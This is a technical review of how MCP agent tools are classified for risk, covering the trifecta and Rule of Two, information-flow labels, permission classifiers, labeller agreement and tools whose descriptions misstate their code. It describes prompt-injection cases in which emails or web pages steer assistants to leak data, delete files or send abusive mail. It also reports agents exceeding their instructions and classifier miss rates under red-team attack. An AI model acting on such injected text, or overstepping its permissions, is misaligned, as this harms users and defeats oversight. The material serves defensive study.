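Few tools complete the trifecta alone. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) labelled 12,230 public MCP tools by three similar roles: bringing in outside text, reading private data, and sending data out. They confirmed at least one role for 1,062 tools, of which 1,043 had exactly one. Only two had all three, and the example they give is a tool that executes commands. The total is probably too low, because the researchers could not sign up for about 30% of the servers.

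The number of tools with two roles also looks too low. Only nine tools were found to bring in outside text and read private data without also sending data out, but by Willison's reasoning any tool that reads a mailbox both brings in outside text and reads private data. Even so, the counts suggest that inspecting tools one at a time would miss nearly every dangerous set.

People put such sets together without noticing. For example, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, a support system and email. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol therefore treat risk as a property of the session. In their example, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent has.

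### Meta's Rule of Two

delete_file has no marks in the table above, which points to a gap in the trifecta. An email that persuades the assistant to wipe a folder steals nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case with a slightly different list:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

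An agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it. read_email and delete_file together pass the trifecta test because nothing leaves the laptop, but they fail Meta's rule because deletion counts as C.

Meta describes three ways to fix an email bot much like the office assistant. The owner can remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, remove B by keeping the bot away from real data, or restrict C by allowing messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. Restricting C seems the most practical for the office assistant, because it has little to do without the mailbox and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text. But restricting send_email would not be enough while run_shell and delete_file can still change things unsupervised.

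An agent may also switch between configurations. It could browse the web without access to private data, then irreversibly lose its ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. Any instruction it picked up on the web would still be in the conversation, but the agent would be unable to send anything out.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomes the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but in a passage he added later, he objects to treating A and C as safe without B. He is right, because an assistant with only search_web and send_email satisfies the rule, yet a malicious web page could still get it to send abusive emails from the employee's address. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists problems it does not prevent, including agent mistakes and users who confirm warnings blindly.

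### Following the data

Both tests depend only on which properties are present, not on what happens to the data, so the office assistant fails them even on a day when it only summarizes newsletters. Flow-based methods check whether data can travel from one tool to another.

Invariant Labs (2025), a security company's research division, looks for dangerous sequences of tool calls before an attack occurs. Its toxic flow analysis labels each tool by how trustworthy its data is, how sensitive that data is, and whether the tool could leak data. It then builds a graph of possible call sequences and scores the dangerous ones. For the office assistant, one of these would be the path from read_email through query_customers to send_email. The method can also use records of what the agent does in production.

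Invariant Labs argues that one must consider every combination of tools, because the agent may use any of them. With six tools there are 63 combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Checking for the trifecta doesn't require searching them all, because adding a tool never removes a property. An owner can check the full set once and look at smaller sets only to decide which tools to drop.

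Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a method in which labels follow the data while the agent runs, as SEP-1913 also proposes for MCP. The labels record whether each piece of data is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources inherits the strictest combination of their labels. Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

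In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer unread email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply that draws on both may go only to people who appear on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

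So the agent may not send the reply to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the same reply without a prompt. The tools, credential and text are the same in both cases, and neither involves an attacker. The difference is who had already received Priya's email, which a label on send_email cannot reflect.

This precision takes work, because adding a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway requires someone to specify the structure of each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. Using MCP's hints takes less work but gives only an approximation, such as always allowing closed-world tools that only read, provided that the hints are true. IBM Research is trying to infer the labels from an agent's code, configuration and behaviour. *Unsafe by Flow*, a 2026 paper,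 applies a related idea inside the server by tracing how requests reach sensitive operations and how outside content reaches the text that the server returns to the model.

Cautious labels also cause false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES, Microsoft's flow-control system, raised an alarm in 94 of 140 harmless scenarios in which no data carried over from source to destination. The paper's own method raised an alarm in one. The comparison is a little unfair because FIDES aims to stop even possible influence, but an employee would see most of those alarms as pointless. FIDES also missed 25 of 30 scenarios in which data crossed between sessions or agents, so strict labels within a session do not help much if the agent saves a secret in one conversation and uses it in another.

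### Why reversibility is not one scale

Risk tiers usually rely on whether an action is reversible. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that reversibility combines several properties that need not occur together, and they focus on five.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Does repeating the call leave things as one call would? | Deleting a file twice does; sending an email twice does not |
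| Invertibility | Can a later action undo the effect? | A calendar entry, yes; a sent email, no |
| Timing and control of externalization | When does the effect reach the outside world, and can the caller hold it back? | A draft can wait; send_email acts at once |
| Determinism | Does the same call always have the same effect? | Not if the tool uses a language model to write its replies |
| Commutativity | Can two effects occur in either order with the same result? | Adding 1 and adding 5 to a counter, yes; editing a file and deleting it, no |

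Adding to a counter commutes, meaning that additions give the same total in any order, but it is not idempotent, because a retry adds the amount again. Deleting a record is idempotent, since repeating it changes nothing further, but it does not commute with a write to the same record. Which tool is safer depends on whether the agent is more likely to repeat calls or to run them alongside someone else's. Commutativity also can't be a label on a single tool, because it is a property of a pair of operations.

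Trofimov and Novikov's main example is an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Both calls succeed, and each price is within the budget, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses 900 euros.

Labeling the flight tool "irreversible" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem, which came from the combined total. Booking in sequence would have helped, because the agent would have known that only 600 euros remained. A read-only price quote or a temporary hold that expires unless the agent confirms it would also have helped. All three depend on how the agent and the services arrange the calls.

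The surviving flight is one of eight anomalies in their catalogue. Three others arise when a payment request times out and the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. The agent may pay twice if it retries, leave the invoice unpaid if it carries on, or get money back for a payment that never happened if it requests a refund. The remaining four are an effect released too early, an action based on something later cancelled, two agents' conflicting changes, and an outsider's reaction to an offer that the agent has since withdrawn. MCP's four hints cannot fully express what a host would need to prevent any of the eight. idempotentHint comes closest, but it does not let the host find out whether the timed-out payment went through.

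### Labelling the tool, the call or the session

Despite these problems, labelling each tool once is popular because it takes little effort. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, a 2026 paper, three language models assign each tool a risk level from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) based only on its name and description. Zhao and colleagues' system needed about 75 seconds of machine time per tool, and their reviewers spent only another 21 seconds checking each tool's labels. The owner can also inspect the labels before the agent does anything. But the label doesn't account for the arguments or the rest of the session, and it goes out of date when a credential changes.

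The classifier that handles most of Claude Code's permission prompts uses extra tokens for each tool call it checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session.

The error rates show a trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. In a summary of Anthropic's results by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real calls, while the full system wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

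People seem to be worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the company had planted. The classifier caught 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but the gap is large. Still, 89% is little reassurance against a determined attacker, who can keep trying. Willison calls even 95% a failing grade in security.

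Other per-call methods raise far more false alarms. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, with the older GPT-4o as the model. The methods flagged between 37% and 90% of harmless cases and missed between 4% and 48% of risky ones. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from real coding traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable. Anyone planning to use a per-call classifier should test it on their own agent's traffic.

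Judging a whole session or plan requires fewer decisions, and people may take these more seriously. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. However, a session's risk changes whenever someone connects a tool or the agent reads something untrusted, so a judgment made at the start may no longer hold later.

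The approaches also combine well. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety layer for financial agents, starts each call at a fixed score of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80, depending on the tool. It then computes separate scores for dangerous parameters, unusual arguments, business facts in the conversation and risky sequences, and takes the highest score, including the starting one. For example, if a call to a tool in the lowest tier (0.10) involves a large amount (0.40) and contains a sign of injected instructions (0.35), the argument score would be 0.75, but a cap reduces it to 0.70, which becomes the score for the call. Because the system takes the maximum, harmless-looking arguments cannot lower the score below the tool's own tier. For the office assistant, this would keep run_shell near the top even if a command looked harmless, while read_email could start low and rise once the mailbox contained a stranger's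 instructions.

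## How consistently do people, rules and models assign the categories?

A minimum score like FinHarness's helps only if the tool is in the right tier. The usual ways to assign a tier are keyword rules, a language model that reads the tool's description, and human experts.

### Keyword rules, language models and people

PolicyLayer's *What is a Tool Risk Category?* describes a commercial system that uses keyword rules to sort more than 18,000 MCP tools into Read, Write, Execute, Destructive and Financial. The rules match patterns in each tool's name, description and input schema, so the same text always gets the same label and anyone can trace why. But the rules match only listed words. They would catch delete_file but miss a tool called tidy_workspace that erases old files, unless its description contained a listed word. The rule-based extractor used by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) in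 *When Neither Side Confirms* left 83% of destructive tools unflagged.

A language model can infer from a description that "tidying" means deleting, but it may label the same text differently on different runs, and it can't detect that a description is false. Human experts often get the same text and read it more slowly, but they can also open the code or ask an administrator what the database account allows.

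Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested four automatic methods on 120 MCP tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labeled each tool with one or more of ten action types, such as read, delete, send and spend, based on its name, description and schema. Yan then measured how often each method matched their consensus. A "main action" match allows missing or extra secondary labels, while a "full set" match requires all labels to be the same.

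| Method | Main action | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 5) | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Keyword matching | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad scopes (read, write or admin), expanded into action types | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Copying the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 45.8% | 43.3% |

The model's figures are slightly inflated because Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine its instructions. On the other 100, it matched the full set of categories 69% of the time. Keyword matching does fairly well on the main action, probably because developers tend to name a tool after it. It does much worse on secondary actions, which matter for a tool that mainly updates records but can also erase them. Copying the categories of the most similar tool works badly, perhaps because a tool that reads files and one that deletes them can have nearly identical descriptions.

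Yan also ran the model ten times on each of 20 tools. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got action labels that varied between runs. The model's own confidence gave little warning, with only 3 of the 120 tools falling below the threshold for human review.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these can mislead when most tools are of one kind. Suppose two people label the same 100 tools, each calls 90 of them read-only, and they agree on 90. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "read-only" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the tools and "not read-only" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

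kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here 0.44 is a fairer summary than 90%. The two people agree that 85 tools are read-only and that 5 are not, but each person thinks 10 tools can change something, and the other calls half of those read-only.

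Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies a common scale by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. These names are only a rough guide, because kappa also depends on how common each category is. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every item belonged to the same class.

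### Stein's 177,436 tools

In the largest test of this kind of labelling, Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and by the finer functions in NIST's first example taxonomy. It read the tool's name, description and schema, along with a summary of the server. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one company's interface, or general-purpose, such as a web browser.

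Stein then recruited 14 validators with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning. According to the paper's main text, each labelled 100 tools. But according to the appendix, eight labelled tools and six labelled servers, which would explain why only six judged generality.

| Label | Applied to | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tools | 81% | 0.7 |
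| Finer function, if the broad type matched | Tools | 85% | 0.5 |
| Kind of work (12 domains) | Tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Kind of work (12 domains) | Servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| Autonomy in making payments | Servers | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow-purpose or general-purpose | Servers | 72% | 0.3 |

The two columns of figures seem to measure different things. The percentages compare the validators with Claude, but a caption in the paper describes kappa as agreement among the validators. If the caption is right, the kappa of 0.3 for generality points to a problem with the category more than with the model, since Claude could hardly match people who did not match one another. Validators might disagree about a mailbox, for example, because it is a single service with a fixed interface but the messages in it can come from anyone.

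A kappa of 0.7 is respectable for perception, reasoning and action. The model and the validators agreed on 81% of these labels, which is good enough for estimating trends but too low for deciding which tools may run unattended.

Stein's main trend is that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, largely because developers downloaded more tools for controlling browsers and computers. Labelling errors are unlikely to have produced a rise that large unless they changed a lot over time. However, "downloads" is a loose measure of use:

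- Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download data. The two package registries that supplied it do not count servers that run remotely or copies that a company has stored.
- A download is an installation, and Stein counts it as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a mail server and only ever reads mail also counts as a user of send_email.
- The tool lists come from README files, the introductory pages of code repositories, and from server descriptions. A README can leave out a tool or advertise one that no longer exists, and Stein captured each server's README only once.

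So developers were increasingly installing servers that can act. How often agents then used them to act is a separate question.

### Risk in real tool calls

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored 998,481 actual tool calls, randomly chosen from Anthropic's public API, on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). It judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% had a human involved in some way.

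This is compatible with Stein's 65%, since an action tool may spend most of its time editing files that someone could restore. But the risk scores are rough, because Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level, and it recommends using them only for comparison. Even the comparisons can be surprising, as when retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and autonomously trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2. An owner who worried more about money than privacy would probably rank those two the other way round.

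Claude also judged each call without seeing the rest of the session, so it could easily miss a dangerous sequence. Some of the calls were probably simulations, and many of the riskiest looked like security tests. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons. Where they could check Claude's judgments, they found it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is likely too high.

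Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the calls in this sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The estimate is uncertain because irreversible calls are so rare that even a low error rate can change it a lot. If a labeller wrongly flagged one reversible call in 200, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8%. A labeller who called everything reversible would be right 99.2% of the time, but with a kappa of 0, meaning agreement no better than chance. Irreversible calls are probably a small share of this traffic, but the true figure could easily be half or double Anthropic's estimate.

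### Which errors matter most

Kappa counts all disagreements equally, but an owner should give some more weight than others. A destructive tool labelled read-only may run unattended, while a read-only tool labelled destructive causes an extra prompt. Iyer and Babu assume this difference in how they treat borderline tools.

The difference can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that a tool is destructive, h the expected harm from letting a destructive tool run unattended, and c the cost of an unnecessary prompt. Asking is worthwhile when

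p × h > (1 − p) × c.

If h is 99 times c, the host should ask whenever p is above 1%. A labeller that picks the more likely category will therefore let far too many tools through, even if it is very accurate.

This makes it more useful to report the two kinds of error separately. Yan did so by simulating a rule that blocks every tool in a given category. Using the model's labels, the rule allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%. Most of the dangerous errors remained because the model had assigned those labels with high confidence.

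Models that can read a tool's code may err on the side of caution. Yao and colleagues gave two models access to the source code and had them label tools as destructive or not, with a third model settling disagreements. Two people then labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels. Their labels matched the models' on 51 of the 56 tools the people were sure about. In the other five cases, the models labelled as destructive a tool that the people considered reversible or harmless.

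Labelling every tool destructive would not solve the problem, because people become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host asked about any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4% of the combinations of host and destructive tool in their main sample would lack human approval. But for tools that had looked destructive and were not, the share of combinations in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% in the applications they studied. The term c in the formula therefore includes more than a few seconds of the employee's time, since each needless prompt makes the next one less effective.

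A correct label can also lead to the wrong decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses that the company examined, Claude Code's classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. More context seems to help. The classifier missed 12% of the synthetic cases that Apollo Research, a safety company, used to attack it. After Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell to 7%.

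### Are finer categories worth it?

More categories don't necessarily lead to less agreement. The lowest kappa in Stein's study was for a choice between two categories, narrow and general. Yan's three annotators chose among ten action types and reached 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The studies used different tools and raters, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Yao and colleagues provide a better comparison, because the same two models labelled the same tools in both ways. The models agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive, with a kappa of 0.70. They also sorted the tools into five tiers by how the server obtains confirmation, from no confirmation to refusing to run until a person has answered, and agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. The tiers are easier to assign because the code shows how the server obtains confirmation, whereas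 whether an action is destructive depends partly on what counts as harm and on whether someone could undo it.

Two raters can agree and both be wrong, so Yao and colleagues also tested how accurately the models assigned the tiers. They edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools so that they knew the right tier for each, left four other tools unchanged, and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models assigned the right tier in all 54 cases.

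Fine categories work much less well when the facts that decide them are not visible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4. R0 tools only read. With R1 tools, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and with R2 tools it can make up for the change with an acceptable remainder. R4 includes anything deliberately sent to outsiders. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help and agreed with only 75, rating 67 tools higher and 6 lower. This was not an independent test, as Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed. The draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, but Sufi put only 2 there. A tool belongs in R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change. A tool description rarely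 contains enough information to tell whether any of these conditions is met.

Some of those disagreements, such as whether a tool is R3 or R4, don't affect the employee, because Waghmare and Sufi's software is set to ask for approval from R2 upwards. But the disagreement is still serious when the five classes are merged into two, R0–R1 and R2–R4. The draft put 65 of the 150 sampled tools below R2 and Sufi put 31 there, so at least 32 tools moved from running without an extra prompt to needing one.

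Merging categories helped more in the comparison between the draft and labels derived from MCP's hints. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, but only 61 of those differences changed whether the software would ask for approval. In 41 of the 61, the hints were more cautious. In the other 20, they would have let a tool run without the approval that the draft required. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, but an owner with limited time to check them should start with those 20.

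## How complete and accurate is what developers publish about their tools?

Most of the labelling methods above start from text the tool's developer wrote. If the developer leaves something out or gets it wrong, a person or model who reads only that text will usually repeat the mistake. Several research groups have counted how often these omissions and errors occur on public MCP servers.

### How many tools carry annotations

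The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov, who took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. They requested the tool list from each remote address but did not call any tools. Slightly more than half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of MCP's four hints and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45% of the tools, and every one of its tools had all four hints. Without this publisher, only 52.8% of tools had any hint and 30.3% had all four.

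About 80% of the publisher's tools have the same four values: read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world. Those values may well be right for tools that look things up, but a template can put them on thousands of tools without anyone thinking about each one, so a hint is weak evidence that somebody chose it. Other developers seem to vary the values a little more. Among servers with several tools and at least some hints, 76.7% used more than one combination of values, although on the median server a single combination covered 79% of the tools.

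Developers marked only 3.1% of all the tools as destructive. The other 97% aren't necessarily harmless, because destructiveHint has no meaning on a tool marked read-only, and many developers omit it. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and developers set about a quarter of those to true. A host that followed MCP's defaults would also treat every unannotated tool as destructive, which would raise the share from 3.1% to at least 29%, or to at least 50% without the dominant publisher. None of these figures is a good estimate of how many tools can destroy something, because the lowest depends on developers volunteering the information and the higher ones mostly reflect missing annotations.

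In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install from npm, a JavaScript package registry, and run on their own machines. A program launched each server once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no annotations. The same program had found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked sample of reference servers and popular community servers.

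*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest omission rate. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools in its sample had annotations. To build the sample, the researchers searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by stars (users' bookmarks) and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers.

| Study | How the servers were chosen | Servers | Tools | Tools without annotations |
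|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | All remote servers in the registry that returned tools | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the dominant publisher | As above | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked sample | Reference and popular servers that started | 16 | About 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random draw | Locally installed npm servers that started | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
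| Shi, Fu and colleagues | Screened GitHub projects, ranked by stars | 100 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how each group found its servers. Trofimov and Novikov reached only hosted servers, while Afsar's random draw contained only servers that run locally. Hosted servers are probably newer on average. Between Afsar's two counts of the registry, 39 days apart, remote-only servers grew in number by 70% and package-only servers by 26%. Developers of newer servers are more likely to know about annotations, which MCP introduced in March 2025. The GitHub sample probably contains more old code, because projects need time to collect stars.

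Afsar attributes the gap between 41.5% and 58.8% to curation, because reference servers tend to have annotations. This is plausible but weakly supported. In the random draw, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. The precision of the rate therefore depends much more on the number of servers than on the number of tools, and the hand-picked sample had only 16 servers. If those servers were also all-or-nothing, one server with 20 tools would change the rate by about 10 points. The GitHub sample also consists of prominent projects, yet it has the worst rate of all.

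Someone connecting an unfamiliar server probably has about an even chance of finding no annotations. None of these counts measured whether the hints are true.

The registry also lists many servers that don't work. In Afsar's random sample of 400 servers, 150 failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials, though some might have started on a second attempt. Trofimov and Novikov found that 48% of the remote servers they contacted failed to connect or timed out. An inventory compiled from the registry would include many tools that nobody can currently call.

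### Missing and thin descriptions

Almost every tool on a working server has a description (2,759 of 2,766 tools in Afsar's random sample), but most descriptions are short. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 65% stated only the tool's basic function, 28% added constraints such as input requirements, and 7% included a security restriction or guidance against misuse. A description that states only the basic function of query_customers might be "look up customer records".

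Many descriptions also contain errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 that gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 that did not describe what a tool returns. They attribute these problems to developers' habit of writing the code first and the description last. A wrong parameter description can cause damage. If the developer of delete_file described its argument as a file name, but the code treated it as a pattern, a name containing an asterisk could delete several files.

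### When the description and the code disagree

The most detailed test of accuracy is the study of description-code inconsistency by Shi and colleagues at Fudan University, a different group from Shi, Fu and colleagues. They compare what the model can see (a tool's name, input schema and description) with the code that runs. Their definition uses four sets:

- Φ_claim is the functionality that the description claims or implies.
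- Φ_act is the functionality that the code provides.
- Ψ_claim is the set of effects on the environment that the description discloses.
- Ψ_act is the set of effects that the code produces.

A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The first condition covers any difference in functionality, in either direction. The second holds only if the code has an effect that the description does not disclose, so a developer who warns about an effect that never occurs has not created an inconsistency. This seems right, since a needless warning is much less dangerous than a missing one.

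Shi and colleagues divide the mismatches into seven types. Their examples are variations on a tool that searches for files by name.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The code does more than the description mentions | A tool for searching local files also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description includes features that the code lacks | A tool for searching local and cloud files searches only local ones |
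| Misclaimed functionality | The code does a different job | A tool for searching files deletes them |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is too vague to establish what the tool does | A search tool's description mentions only "processing" files |
| Resource overconsumption | The code uses far more resources than a reader would expect | The tool indexes the entire disk before each search |
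| State mutation | The code makes an undisclosed lasting change | The tool gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | The code sends sensitive data elsewhere without disclosing it | The tool uploads the search query to a remote server |

They also found real tools whose descriptions didn't match their code. One was described as offering local weather forecasts, but it looked up exchange rates. Another was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's own machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but it accepted any command and saved the changes, so it posed the same danger as query_customers.

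### How DCIChecker works

Reading thousands of tools by hand would take too long, so Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. It works in two stages.

The first stage collects the material to compare. The program searches a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool and extracts each tool's name, schema, description and the function that runs when an agent calls it. Since that function often calls other functions to do most of the work, the program follows those calls through the project's own code, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reading secret keys, and records their arguments where it can. For example, a fixed web address would show where a tool sends data.

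Three levels of calls appear to be enough for most tools. In a sample of 9,975 tools, about 85% had no further calls to the project's own functions after two levels. Of the calls that DCIChecker did not follow at the third level, only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code, but 43% led to external libraries, so it could miss effects inside them. It also never runs the tool, so it may miss behaviour that depends on settings or on a server's reply.

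In the second stage, DCIChecker uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the description with the code. It uses a direct prompt to check whether the two are consistent and a reverse prompt to check whether they are inconsistent. For each prompt, the model must give a label (consistent, or a type of inconsistency) and its reasons. If the two labels match, DCIChecker accepts that label. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to have the model examine the evidence and both sets of reasons, and decide whether the alleged problem is real or trivial.

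The two questions produce very different answers. Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 400 real tools that people had also labelled. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

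The model accepted more than half of the inconsistent tools when asked whether a tool's description matches its code. When asked to find a mismatch, it found every one but also raised many false alarms. The two prompts gave different labels for 38% of the tools, so arbitration decided many of the labels. Anyone using a model to check a tool's documentation should probably use both prompts.

Scanners built for other purposes miss most inconsistent tools. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents, flagged 50, and Semgrep, a general code scanner, flagged 5. These scanners look for malicious instructions or unsafe code, and a tool can be inconsistent without containing either.

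### How common the mismatches are

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 public servers written in Python and extracted 19,200 tools. Of these, 2,170 had no description, perhaps because MCP's Python kit can take the description from a comment in the code, and some developers don't realise they need to write one. That left 17,030 tools to check.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, 9.93% of the extracted tools and 11.2% of those it checked. In total, 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Someone who connected three servers chosen at random from the full set would have roughly a 73% chance of getting at least one flagged tool.

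However, 60% of the cases came from just 183 servers, each with three or more flagged tools. On servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same habits and templates across tools. If so, finding one misleading description is a reason for an owner to check the server's other tools.

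Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. The four functional types together made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools. Since each tool was counted only under its main type, the number of tools with undeclared side effects is probably higher.

An overclaim makes a capability inventory list something the agent cannot do, which usually results in a failed task. Undeclared functions and side effects are worse for security because they leave out something the agent can do. By this measure, the 9.93% overstates the security problem.

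But some overclaims are dangerous because the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool for trading on a cryptocurrency exchange required the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. An owner who had read the description might reasonably have let the agent use the tool without adding a separate approval step, and the agent could then have traded without anyone's approval.

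### How many mismatches does DCIChecker miss?

The reported recall of 97.5% is too high for the full set of tools because of how Shi and colleagues chose the test sample. They took 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the paper's authors independently checked every tool, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed inconsistencies among the passed tools. DCIChecker thus found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, which gives the recall of 97.5%.

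In the full set, though, the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Misses can occur only among the tools it passed, so the balanced sample gives them too little weight. The following correction is a new estimate from the published counts and not a result that Shi and colleagues report:

- Correctly flagged tools: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Missed tools: (17,030 − 1,907) × 5/200 ≈ 378
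- Recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%
- Share of checked tools that are inconsistent: (1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13%

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, so DCIChecker could have missed between 120 and 870 tools. Recall would then be between 68% and 94%, and the share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%. These ranges account only for sampling error in the misses, not for mistakes by the human checkers, who may have been influenced if they knew DCIChecker's decisions. The misses don't affect the 96% precision, which is calculated only from the flagged tools.

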